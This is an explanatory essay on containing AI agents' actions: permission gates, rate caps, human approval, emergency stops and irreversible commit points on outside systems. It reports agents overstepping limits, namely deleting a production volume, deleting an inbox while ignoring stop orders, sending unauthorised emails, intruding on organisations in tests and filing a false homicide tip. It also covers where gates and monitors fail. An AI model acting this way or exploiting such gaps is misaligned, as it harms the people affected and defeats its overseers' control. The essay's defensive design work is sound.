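The credential seems the best place to stop this kind of deletion. Nobody at PocketOS expected an agent to delete a volume, so they probably wouldn't have written a harness rule against it or labeled the token file as dangerous. A token limited to domain changes would have blocked the deletion even though nobody foresaw it. But PocketOS may not have been able to create such a token, and only Railway could add a confirmation step or a recovery window to its API. A company that depends on another firm's system can ask whether it offers limited tokens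 and these safeguards before giving an agent access.

Crane similarly concludes that enforcement belongs in the API and its tokens, not in text the model is supposed to obey. That fits this case, but a narrow token would not stop a harmful action of a kind the agent needs to perform. The retailer's agent has to issue refunds, and only a gate with access to the order history can identify the wrong ones.

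### Between the check and the execution

A gate checks an action before it takes effect, and the facts can change in between. Suppose the retailer's agent proposes to delete an old storage volume, and the gate confirms that no service is using it. One second later, a developer attaches the volume to the live shop. The deletion request arrives a second after that, and the shop loses its data even though the gate's rule was sensible and its information was correct at the time of the check. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

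The risk grows with the length of the gap. If a fact changes at random, on average *λ* times a day, the chance that it changes during a gap of *t* days is

1 − e^(−*λt*).

If the facts a gate checks change once a day on average, the chance that they change in a two-second gap between the check and the action is about 1 in 43,000. If the request waits four hours for a person's approval, the chance is about 15 per cent. A gate should therefore check the facts again after a long wait. Errico similarly says that the gate has to verify that the permissions behind a request are still current, since somebody may have revoked them.

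The best remedy is for the target system to make the check and the change in a single step. The harness could send the request "delete this volume if no service is using it", and the provider would refuse if a service had started using it. Many databases can do this by combining the condition and the change in one transaction. A gate in the harness isn't enough on its own, because other people and programs can start using the volume between the check and the deletion.

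The action can also change after the gate checks it. The harness has to execute exactly the arguments that the gate examined, so the agent must not be able to edit them in between. Even if the arguments stay the same, a name in them can come to refer to something else. "The latest backup" may be one file during the check and another during the deletion, so the gate should replace such a name with a fixed identifier before it decides.

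A shell command may do something different the second time it runs. *Tether* avoids this by applying the file changes it recorded during the trial run instead of running the command again. It therefore applies the same changes it checked, although another program could have altered the real files in the meantime.

A vendor's hook for outside checks may not stop a tool call if the tool starts before the check returns its answer. Errico requires the vendor to wait for that answer, and doesn't count a hook that only reports the call while the tool is already running.

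Whoever creates a long-lived token decides that day what it may do, and the receiving system can keep applying that decision for months, even after the job, the staff and the software have changed. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens and has the user choose which projects to include. An expiry date doesn't reduce what a token may do, but it does mean somebody has to decide again when the token expires.

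## Limits, holds, approvals and emergency stops

A gate that can only allow or refuse will handle some requests badly. Suppose a customer's $600 coffee machine arrives broken. The gate refuses the refund because it exceeds the retailer's daily limit, although any supervisor would approve it. The gate needs a third option for such requests, such as holding them for a supervisor to review. It also needs a limit on the total of small refunds, because the agent might send $40 refunds to dozens of people who never asked for one, and each refund would pass every rule.

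### Answers between yes and no

| Gate's answer | Result for the $600 refund | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| refuse, with a reason | the agent learns why and can propose something else | it may try another route to the same refund |
| alter | the gate saves the refund as a draft | the agent may report that the money has gone out |
| delay | the refund goes out in an hour unless someone cancels it | the customer waits, and the facts may change |
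| ask a person | a supervisor decides | the supervisor may approve without looking |
| stop the agent | the whole run ends | other work stays half done |
| withdraw access | the payment provider rejects all the agent's refunds | other programs with the same credential fail too |

A refusal is more useful when it includes a reason. If the agent learns that the customer has reached the daily limit, it can request approval. In the Sapien tests on longer tasks, most refused agents recovered within one retry. But an agent that knows the reason might also get around the limit by offering store credit instead. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that answers each denied call with an instruction not to pursue the same action by other means. This instruction is only a directive control, so the gate's rules still have to cover store credit.

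Repeated refusals should trigger a stronger response than a single refusal. When the reviewing model in Claude Code's Auto Mode refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software halts the agent and brings in the user, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If no user is present, it ends the process. Anthropic found that Auto Mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. At that rate, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before reaching twenty mistaken refusals. Three mistaken refusals in a row are more likely than that rate suggests, because the model will probably repeat its mistake if the agent retries the same harmless action.

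Altering an action works best when the new version does less and is easy to reverse. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the harness can save a support agent's reply as a draft for a person to review. Changing an amount is riskier. If the gate cuts a $600 refund to $500 and the harness reports only that the refund succeeded, the agent will tell the customer to expect $600.

A delay suits actions that can wait, such as the refunds that Ligatti and colleagues' monitor holds back. Holding large refunds for an hour lets staff cancel a wrong one, but only if someone checks the queue in that time.

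### Agentao's order of rules

Agentao's permission function takes a proposed tool call, the state of the run and the active policy, and returns one of three results:

*D*(tool, arguments, state, policy) ∈ {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}.

PROMPT means that the harness asks for confirmation, usually from a person. The function works through the policy in a fixed order:

1. If the call fails a built-in safety check, deny it.
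2. If the run is in read-only mode and the tool can change something, deny it.
3. If a prohibition for this particular run matches the call, deny it.
4. Go through the organisation's own rules in order and return the result of the first match.
5. Do the same with the rules of the current mode, such as one that allows edits within a single project.
6. If nothing has matched, prompt if the tool's settings require confirmation, and otherwise allow.

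Suppose the retailer prohibits refunds to any account with a fraud alert (step 3) and writes three rules of its own (step 4). The gate allows a refund that keeps the customer's daily total within $500, prompts for approval of one that keeps it within $2,000, and denies any that would take the total higher. The $600 refund for the coffee machine passes steps 1 to 3 and matches the $2,000 rule, so a supervisor receives the request. If the account had a fraud alert, step 3 would deny the refund before the request reached the supervisor.

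The first matching rule decides at step 4, so a rule at the top that allowed all refunds to people who have been customers for five years would let a $5,000 refund go out without a prompt.

Jin and colleagues write that Agentao refuses unknown tools and unclear cases. However, Step 6 allows any registered tool that no rule covers, unless its settings require confirmation, so a new gift-card tool could still be allowed. The policy in their support example has a similar weakness. It sends a reply automatically if the call states a confidence of at least 0.9, but the model supplies that number, so the model can in effect approve its own reply.

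There may be nobody to answer a prompt at night, so for unattended jobs Jin and colleagues have the organisation set the permissions in advance and limit the number of steps. If a refusal prevents a run from finishing, the run fails visibly so that someone can look into it later. They haven't measured how often Agentao blocks the right actions or how much work it prevents.

### Caps and the exposure formula

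Now take the agent that sends unrequested $40 refunds. Each is below the daily limit and goes to the original card, so the gate has no reason to refuse any one of them. The damage depends on how fast the agent works and how long it takes people to stop it:

exposure = actions per minute × minutes until the stop works × loss per action.

At 20 refunds a minute, the agent issues 120 refunds worth $4,800 in six minutes. The six minutes run from the first wrong refund until the stop takes effect. In that time, someone has to notice the problem, decide that it is serious, find the right switch and use it.

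A cap reduces the exposure without waiting for anyone. Suppose the gate allows 30 refunds in any ten minutes and then refuses all refunds until a person resets it. It reaches the cap after 90 seconds, and the loss is $1,200. With a cap of *N* actions, the formula becomes

exposure = min(actions per minute × minutes, *N*) × loss per action.

Without the reset, the earliest refunds would drop out of the count after ten minutes and the agent could issue another thirty. A limit on the rate alone, such as five refunds a minute, gives people more time to respond but does not stop the loss.

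| Limit | Refunds after 6 minutes | Refunds after 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 120 | 240 |
| 5 a minute | 30 | 60 |
| 30, then a person has to reset the gate | 30 | 30 |

A cap on the number of refunds doesn't limit the size of each one. Thirty refunds of $500 come to $15,000, so the retailer also needs a cap on total value. Both caps must apply to all its agents combined, because four agents with a cap of 30 each could issue 120 refunds.

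A cap is fairly easy to set if normal traffic is far below the dangerous level. The retailer's 10,000 refunds a month average between two and three every ten minutes, so a cap of 30 per ten minutes leaves room for a busy afternoon. After a product recall, the cap might block a hundred legitimate refunds, and a supervisor would have to raise it. Caps don't protect against a single action that does all the damage, as in the PocketOS deletion.

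### The precedent in share trading

In stock markets, trading programs were sending orders faster than people could read them long before language-model agents existed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded with the Market Access Rule, adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one.

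As the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets out in *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, a firm needs controls "reasonably designed" to reject certain orders before they enter the market:

- orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders outside appropriate limits on price or size, judged singly or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates;
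- orders that don't meet legal requirements that apply before entry, or that involve securities the customer may not trade.

The limits on total exposure and on orders over a short period are caps in the sense used here. The firm must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, although it may assign some of the legal checks by contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker. Exclusive control resembles Schneider's requirement that the monitored program can't change the monitor. The rule also includes a detective control, since surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of executed trades.

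The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a failure at a firm that lacked adequate controls of this kind. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in its order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August, orders that reached this server activated an old function that no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after filling the customer's order.

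In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million. In the exposure formula, this is roughly 89,000 executions a minute for 45 minutes at a loss of $115 each, or $10 million a minute. The $115 is only an average, because Knight lost the money on the resulting positions as a whole.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected the limit to the router. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If these positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic stop at that point would have prevented nearly all the loss, but it might also have interrupted legitimate trades, since the account held positions from several sources.

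Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after execution. It raised no alerts, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly find the source. Before the opening, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

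The firm's checks on customer orders didn't help either, because the router generated the bad orders after those checks. The SEC says Knight lacked controls such as a comparison of the orders entering the router with those leaving it. The retailer could similarly compare the number of refunds leaving its harness with the number of customers who have asked for one. Forty refunds for three requests would be a reason to stop, even if each refund looked normal.

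### What an approver needs to see

A person can judge cases that no rule anticipates, provided the approval request describes what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, gives the example of a prompt that asks a programmer to approve an ordinary build command. One of the project's software packages is malicious, and building it secretly copies the programmer's login key. The programmer can't discover the theft by reading the command, however carefully.

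For the $600 refund, the supervisor needs to see the amount, the customer, the order, the earlier refunds and the evidence of damage. The gate should take these from the company's records rather than from the agent's summary. The supervisor should also know whether the company can cancel the refund later. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends showing more clearly whether an action can be reversed. It also recommends distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. The agent should propose another card if the supervisor objects only to the one it chose, but it should stop seeking the refund if the supervisor refuses to give this customer one at all.

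For files, an organisation can let the agent work first and review the result before it becomes permanent. Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and prompts during the work only for sensitive access. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject it in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users were interrupted less. Users review actual changes to files instead of guessing what a command will do. Holding changes for review can't work for an email that has to leave the company to have any effect.

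### How carefully people approve

Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic count found 93 per cent. Careful users would also approve 97 per cent of prompts if only 3 per cent were for bad actions, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness.

In a controlled test for Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto Mode blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only 6 that it missed.

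The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its automatic reviewer does better. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall over the session. Anthropic has since made Auto Mode the default for most individual and team plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto Mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

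Programmers' own accounts fit the test fairly well. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skim them and 21 per cent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, which suggests that fewer, more selective prompts would get more attention.

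In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

| Who decides | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
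| the user, for every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| a model, which passes doubtful actions to the user | 54% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| standing rules that the user wrote beforehand | 40% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The model passed all seven excess actions to the user, so a person approved every one that went ahead. The standing rules did worst because participants mostly used them to put off the decision. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the excess actions.

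Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because Yan counted an action as excessive if the task didn't call for it, and a traveller may still want a $12 insurance policy. Even so, Yan's participants refused far more than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that they faced at most 18 prompts, each of which plainly described the data, recipient or amount involved.

In the earlier calculation, a gate that stops eight of ten wrong refunds left the retailer with a monthly loss of $2,500. If the gate instead sends those eight to a supervisor who refuses 60 per cent of them, the loss rises to $6,500. If the supervisor refuses only 14 per cent, it rises to $11,100, not much less than the $12,500 the company would lose without a gate. Supervisors who know the business may do better than either group, but the company can find out only by testing them. It could occasionally add invented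 bad refunds to the queue and count how many the supervisors refuse.

Careful approval takes time. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt when they decided on every action. If a supervisor needs two minutes to open an order and check a photograph, reviewing all 10,000 refunds a month would take 333 hours, about two full-time jobs. Reviewing only 200 doubtful ones would take less than seven hours. The customer also has to wait. If nobody answers in time, the gate should treat silence as a refusal, since otherwise every request would be approved whenever the supervisor was away.

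People seem to pay more attention to large decisions than to small ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. The retailer's supervisor could approve a plan to refund 80 customers for a recalled kettle, and the gate could then allow only those customers and amounts. Without the gate's check, the agent could depart from the plan after approval.

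### Stopping an agent that is already running

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw work on her email inbox. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages without asking. She repeatedly ordered it to stop, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Yue wrote that she "couldn't stop it from my phone" and had to run to the computer that hosted it (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She told the agent in a message, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

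Yue believes the agent lost her instruction through context compaction. When a session grows longer than the model can take in, the harness shortens the older part, and details can be lost. She had first tried the agent on a small practice inbox, where it worked as expected, but her real inbox was much larger. Her explanation is plausible, although nobody seems to have confirmed it independently. Zhong and colleagues counted 28 reports in which an agent lost an instruction this way, and 38 in which the agent ignored one.

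A stop sent as a message has the same weakness as the instruction to confirm. The harness has to deliver it, perhaps only after the current batch of tool calls, and the model has to obey it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test of this in which the experimenter gives an agent a harmless multi-step task, sends a halt after the first or second command, and counts the commands that follow. A company could run this test on its own agent, but a good result would only show that the agent usually complies.

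*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends placing stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. It also recommends a range of measures, from slowing the agent down, to pausing and isolating it, to ending it completely. In Agentao, switching to read-only mode would be a moderate measure. Step 2 would then deny every new call that changes something, but the agent could still read records and explain what it had been doing.

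Even a stop that doesn't depend on the model may leave something running. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists several places where people can halt an agent and notes that different companies control them. The table combines some of these with the retailer's own options.

| Stop | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| message to the agent | possibly nothing | everything, if the model doesn't comply |
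| gate refuses all changes | new actions through the gate | calls that have already passed it |
| operator kills the harness | the agent's loop | scripts that the agent started separately |
| payment provider revokes the credential | new refunds from any program that uses it | refunds that the provider has accepted |
| model provider stops answering | new proposals | tool calls that the model has already issued |
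| operator cuts the power | everything on that machine | effects on other systems |

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports that in current agent frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build harnesses, a tool can finish its work after the framework has reported that the run is cancelled or has timed out. Related actions can also go ahead while one is waiting for approval. For example, if an agent proposes a refund and an email telling the customer about it, the framework may hold the refund for a supervisor but send the email at once. If the supervisor then refuses the refund, the customer has already read that it is coming. The paper proposes an external gate that holds every action during the pause, including those that need no approval of their own.

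To stop a runaway refund agent, the retailer should therefore block new calls at the gate first, because this is fastest, then kill the agent's processes and revoke its credential. Revoking the credential is less disruptive if each agent has a separate one, because the online shop can keep issuing refunds with its own. Staff should rehearse the procedure and time it, because the exposure formula uses that time in minutes.

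### When to let the agent finish

Stopping at once was clearly right for Yue's inbox, because each deletion was a complete action and an earlier stop could only have saved more messages. Other jobs pass through intermediate states that are worse than either the beginning or the end. For example, if the retailer's agent is moving stock records between tables and stops after removing a record from the old table but before adding it to the new one, the shop will show the product as unavailable.

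A refund has a short period of this kind, between the harness sending the payment request and recording the result. If an operator kills the agent during that period, the customer has the money but the retailer's log has no entry, and a restarted agent may pay again. *Stop Means Stop* found a related fault in existing frameworks, where resuming a paused run can repeat an action that had already taken effect. The stop should let the current refund and its log entry finish, then block the next refund.

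More generally, finishing makes sense if the loss expected before the next safe point is smaller than the harm from the half-finished state. Suppose the stock transfer needs another 20 seconds and a half-finished transfer would cost $2,000 in lost sales and repairs. If the agent does $5 of damage a second in the meantime, waiting costs only $100. If it is also leaking customer records, the operator should cut it off and repair the stock table afterwards. Engineers can often avoid the choice by putting the steps into one database transaction, which the database cancels as a whole if the agent stops partway. Where this is impossible, the company may need a compensating action to offset the completed half.

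Knight's staff faced a harder decision because they didn't know the cause. Disconnecting the router would have left the firm with billions of dollars in unwanted shares, but leaving it connected added more every second. They tried to repair the system while it was running, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Further orders then activated the old function on those servers as well. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

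The retailer can write such guidance in advance. For each long job, it should record where the job can safely stop and how long the agent takes to reach that point. The operator's stop command can then let the agent continue to that point, and the system kills the agent if it exceeds a time limit.

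## Actions that take effect on someone else's system

The retailer can block almost anything on its own machines, but once a request reaches another organisation, that organisation's rules and software determine what happens to it. Killing the retailer's agent stops its programs, but the payment provider will still pay out any refund it has already accepted, and an email that has reached a customer's mail server will stay there.

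### The commit point

The retailer can block a request before it leaves. Afterwards, the commit point depends on the other organisation. A payment provider might let the retailer cancel refunds until midnight, when the provider sends the day's payments to the banks. If the harness requests a refund at noon, the commit point is midnight. If the provider instead pays out immediately, the commit point comes within seconds of the request.

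After the commit point, the retailer can check what happened, ask someone else to reverse it, or take a second action to offset the first. *Towards an Integrated Conceptual Modelling Kernel for Business Transaction Workflows* (2021) gives an example of an offsetting action from the handling of road closures. An official rejects an application to close a road after the office has already written to other parties for their views. The software restores the office's own database and sends out a notice with corrected information, but the people who received the first letter have already read it.

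The other party can also make the commit point come earlier. *Checkpoint-based rollback recovery in session programming* (2023) studies programs that exchange messages and can return to saved states, called checkpoints. In one example, a customer of a video service sets a checkpoint and chooses a picture quality, and then the service sets its own checkpoint. If the customer then asks to go back, the programs return only to the service's checkpoint, so the customer can't change the picture quality.

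The retailer has the same problem with a supplier that accepts cancellations until it starts packing an order. The supplier may start after an hour or a day, and may not tell the retailer. When writing rules for such orders, the retailer should assume it can't cancel them.

### The output commit problem

Computer scientists met this difficulty when they studied how systems recover from crashes. A program can save its state periodically and restart from the last saved state after a crash. Suppose the retailer's refund program saves its state at 14:00, sends a $60 refund request at 14:01 and crashes at 14:02. When it restarts from the 14:00 state, it has no record of the refund and may pay the customer again.

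Researchers who study distributed systems (groups of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages) call this the output commit problem. A system can roll back its own state but not a message that the outside world has received. The usual remedy is to hold each outgoing message until the system has saved enough information to reconstruct the state it was in when it produced the message. The refund program would record the refund permanently at 14:01 and only then send the request. This prevents the system from losing track of a refund, but it doesn't prevent a wrong refund.

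Cooperating programs have a better remedy, because the receiver can roll back too. *Active Virtual Network Management Protocol* describes a method called Time Warp, in which a program that detects an error returns to an earlier state and sends an "anti-message" for every invalid message it has sent since that point. An anti-message is identical to the original except for one bit, and when the two meet, they cancel each other. This works only if the receiver runs the same protocol, so it can't undo the retailer's email once a customer has read it.

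Cooperating systems can also agree on an action before any of them carries it out. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* describes two-phase commit, in which a coordinator first asks every participant to prepare. If one of them doesn't report in time that it is ready, the coordinator tells the others to abort. Otherwise they all commit. But if the coordinator fails after everyone has reported ready, the participants can't tell whether it decided to commit or abort, and they have to wait until somebody repairs it. Few outside companies would want their systems to wait because of a fault at the retailer. Card payments offer a limited version, in which a shop reserves an amount on a customer's card and collects it later.

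*Cordon* (2026) applies these ideas to agents that use tools. It treats a group of actions *T* as one transaction, which may commit only under three conditions:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

The first condition is that the transaction fits *C*ₜ, which combines the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy. The second is that the system is still holding all the outside effects, *E*. The third is that it can restore the local state, *W* and *D*.

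If the retailer's agent edits an order, requests a refund and emails the customer about it, a system of this kind would hold the refund and the email while it checked all three actions together. If the check failed, the system would undo the edit and discard the refund and the email. If the check passed, it would release them, each with an identifier that lets a cooperating receiver recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. After their release, *Cordon* offers only an audit record or a compensating action.

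The system can't release the refund and the email at the same moment, so one may go out while the other fails. The retailer should send the refund first and the email once the provider has confirmed it, because a refund without an explanation may puzzle a customer, but an email about a refund that never arrives is worse. Similarly, according to *Principles for Inconsistency* (2009), a program typically takes real-world actions after its database transaction has committed, because it can't roll them back if the transaction fails.

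Payments and messages often can't be undone because the agent doesn't own them, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work. The survey found that only 27 of the 435 works it classified offer any way to roll back.

### Four timelines

The letters on the arrows show who can still stop an action at each stage: the sender (S), an intermediary (I) or the receiver (R). Each party's last chance to stop the action comes at the end of the last arrow with its letter, and the commit point is at the end of the last arrow with an S.

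```
Email           proposed --S--> at mail service --I--> at receiver's server --R--> read
Bank payment    proposed --S--> at own bank --I--> at payee's bank --R--> withdrawn
Web form        proposed --S--> at filter service --I--> at the website --R--> staff act
Cloud deletion  proposed --S--> accepted --S,R--> 48 hours over --R--> last copy erased
```

The retailer's gate can refuse to send an email, or its mail software can hold it for ten minutes. Once the email leaves, an outside mail service can scan it and block it. The receiver's mail server can reject it or put it in a spam folder, and the receiver's staff can remove it before anybody reads it. Without a hold, an email can pass through all of these stages within a minute. In rare cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sent unauthorised emails to complete its tasks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical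 Weapon Development, Deception*. A hold would have given someone a chance to cancel them.

How long a bank payment can be stopped depends on the bank and the type of payment. An instant transfer may reach the payee's bank in seconds, but the retailer can usually cancel a payment dated next Monday until the weekend, so its commit point is later than the diagram shows. While the payment is still at the retailer's bank, that bank can stop it if it suspects fraud. After that, only the payee or the payee's bank can return the money, and once the payee has withdrawn it, that bank may have nothing left to freeze.

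Few websites let a visitor withdraw a web form, so an agent's operator usually has to block the submission before the agent clicks "Submit". Some sites use an outside service to filter automated traffic before it reaches them. The site can also discard a submission or hold it for review until its staff act on it.

**Cloud deletion.** The last line shows a provider with a recovery window, such as the 48 hours that Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS deletion. The sender can reverse the deletion during this window, even though the provider has accepted the request. After the window ends, the provider may still have a separate copy, as Railway did, but the sender has to ask for it. Without a recovery window, the commit point is the moment the provider accepts the request.

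A later commit point helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the retailer notices mistakes at random times, after *m* hours on average, the earlier formula for changing facts also gives the chance of noticing one within a window of *w* hours:

1 − e^(−*w*/*m*).

If people take four hours on average to notice a mistake, a ten-minute hold on email would catch about 4 per cent of mistakes, and a 48-hour window on deletions would catch almost all of them. If nobody checks deletions and the average time to notice a mistake is 30 days, the 48-hour window would catch only about 6 per cent.

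### Requests that a local gate judges badly

A gate at the retailer checks requests before they leave, which is the right time to stop them. But a request doesn't always show what will happen on the other system. A gate that checks only the request fails in each of the following cases, and the control still available to the retailer differs from case to case.

**An action's effect depends on the state of the system that receives it.** Suppose an agent orders 40 kettles every month by entering "40" in the quantity field on a supplier's website. One month the supplier starts selling kettles in cases of twelve, so the same entry orders 480. The gate has no information that shows the change. By Alglave and Cousot's result on situations that look alike, it could block the mistaken order only by also blocking the correct orders for 40 kettles.

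If the supplier's system accepts conditional orders, the retailer's agent can request 40 kettles on the condition that the total is at most $1,200. Otherwise, the agent can open the page that shows the total, and the gate can check the figure before the agent makes the final click. The price could still change between the check and the click, so a quotation that the supplier guarantees for an hour is better.

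**A permission or scheduled job takes effect later.** To apologise for late deliveries, the agent asks the payment provider to send a customer $40 every week. The amount is far below the $500 daily limit, so the gate allows the request. Over a year the customer receives $2,080. The provider starts each later payment, so none passes through the gate. For the retailer, these payments are only-observable, and they continue after an operator kills the agent.

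When an agent schedules recurring payments, the gate has to treat creating the schedule as the action and count its full value, which is the amount of each payment times the number of payments. A schedule without an end date has no upper limit on its total, so the gate should refuse it. The retailer also needs a list of the schedules its agents have created, because an emergency stop has to cancel those too. The same applies to permissions. If the agent sets up a rule that forwards support mail to an outside contractor, the gate checks only one change of settings, but the rule will disclose every later message.

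**Another company's agent carries out the action.** Suppose the retailer's agent asks the delivery company's agent to sort out a customer's lost parcel. The delivery company's agent may search the depot, pay compensation, telephone the customer or pass the job to a third firm. The retailer's gate receives only the request, and any gate at the delivery company enforces that company's policy.

The retailer can still limit what it hands over. It can supply the parcel number and postcode but not the customer's full record, and a credential that permits one claim of up to $100 but not general access to its account. It can also require the other agent to propose its steps first and wait for an answer, as in the first phase of two-phase commit. Whether the other agent waits depends on its own harness, so this requirement belongs in the contract between the companies as well as in the message. *Always-On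 Agents* also recommends that every outside effect carry a reference to the records that justified it. If the retailer later finds that a parcel record was wrong, it can then trace which requests to correct.

**The action discloses information.** The commit point is the moment someone else receives the information, and no later action can make it secret again. The recipient may agree to delete a file, but the retailer can't confirm that no copy exists. A web search can also disclose information. If the agent searches for a customer's name together with "chargeback fraud", the search company receives an accusation against that customer.

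The best control is to give the agent only the information its task requires. The gate can also remove unneeded fields from an outgoing message, such as the home address in a question about a product. Instead of attaching a file, the retailer can send a link that requires a login. This moves the commit point from when the email arrives to when somebody opens the file, and the retailer can disable the link before then.

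### Controls run by intermediaries and receivers

Other organisations' controls can stop some actions that the retailer's gate misses, because they often use better information. The payment provider may know that a bank has just blocked a card. A mail server may have received three hundred copies of the same message that morning from three hundred different senders.

However, a receiver designs its controls to protect itself. A payment provider that bears some of the cost of fraud has a reason to question an unusual refund, while a supplier has much less reason to question an order for 480 kettles.

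A receiver may also fail to notice an attack on its own systems. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. In one incident, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application.

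The retailer should therefore arrange outside controls in advance, where the other company offers them. Its payment provider might enforce a daily total for refunds, and its bank might require a second employee to release any transfer above $5,000. A limit at the provider keeps working even if the retailer's gate crashes or an attacker takes over its server. But the retailer has contracts with only a few outside companies, and the agent can send a form to thousands of others whose controls the retailer has never examined.

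A website's controls work better if the sender marks its requests as automated and gives a contact address. The website could then reject those requests, put them in a separate queue or report a problem within hours. Some sites would turn away useful agents along with harmful ones. The harness has to add the marking, because a model might leave it out.

### The false homicide tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. It was taking part in an automated test that consisted of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of those pages described the murder and included a police form for tips from the public.

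Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open accounts, log in, enter personal data or make "destructive" submissions, but had not told it not to submit forms. The tip it sent to Philadelphia police began "I may have information regarding this case" and said the sender remembered someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The tip asked the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields empty.

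The police website flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Officials didn't explain why. The empty contact fields may have contributed, but the filter might have passed a tip with an invented name and phone number.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | the model submits the form |
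| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the submission |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police, by the police's account; Anthropic's report gives 8 October |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report, and the police issue a press release |

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and, according to the police's dates, another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If the tip had passed the filter, detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone told them it was false. A 48-hour window for withdrawing tips wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic found the tip too late to use it.

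Anthropic discovered this in a review of test records that it had begun in July. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the review first covered cybersecurity tests, where internet access was supposed to be off. Anthropic later widened it to tests in which the model could reach the internet, and looked for severe incidents before milder ones. That order is reasonable, but it meant that Anthropic reached less noticeable mistakes in ordinary tests last.

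According to Anthropic, the model was apparently only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Its intent matters for judging the model but makes little difference to the police, since a detective would have read the same words either way. The police said the false tip was no less serious just because their systems hadn't been breached.

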